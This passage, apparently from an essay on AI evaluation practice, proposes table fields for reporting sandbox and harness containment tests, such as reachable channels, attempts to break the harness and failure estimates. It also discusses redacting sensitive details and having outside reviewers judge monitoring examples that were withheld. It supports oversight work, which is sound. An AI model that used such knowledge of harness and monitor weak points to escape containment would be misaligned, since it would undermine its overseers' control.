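| Channels | The services, credentials and outside connections that agents can reach, and which of these the test included |
| Checks before the run | Who verified the network and permissions, how, and when |
| Attempts to break the harness | Who or which model tried, with what budget, and how many attempts succeeded |
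| Common points of failure | Any service, credential or log on which several safeguards depend |
| Failure estimate | The assumed chance of failure, the harm expected afterwards and the resulting total risk |
| Expiry | The changes that would require a new test, such as a stronger model or a new connected service |

Some of this is already becoming normal practice. Anthropic asks its partners to verify the configuration before every cybersecurity evaluation and to confirm that the task can be solved. Reporting those checks would take little extra work.

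The failure estimate would be the least certain entry, so a range is better than a single number. In the example, an evaluator who put the chance of failure between 1% and 20% would report a total risk of about 1.5% to 11%. That range is wide but more informative than an unqualified 1%. A reader who disagreed could also substitute their own estimate.

Publishing all of this in detail could help an intruder, particularly while a weakness remains unfixed. Cotra wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that readers can form their own views, but accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. She cites METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack as an example of this approach, but even there METR did not publish its prompts or code.

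An outside reviewer can examine the sensitive details and report how they affect the conclusion. The examples Anthropic withheld from its August report, for instance, made its monitoring look worse to Jurkovic and colleagues. A laboratory can keep such examples confidential and still include their effect in its published failure estimate.
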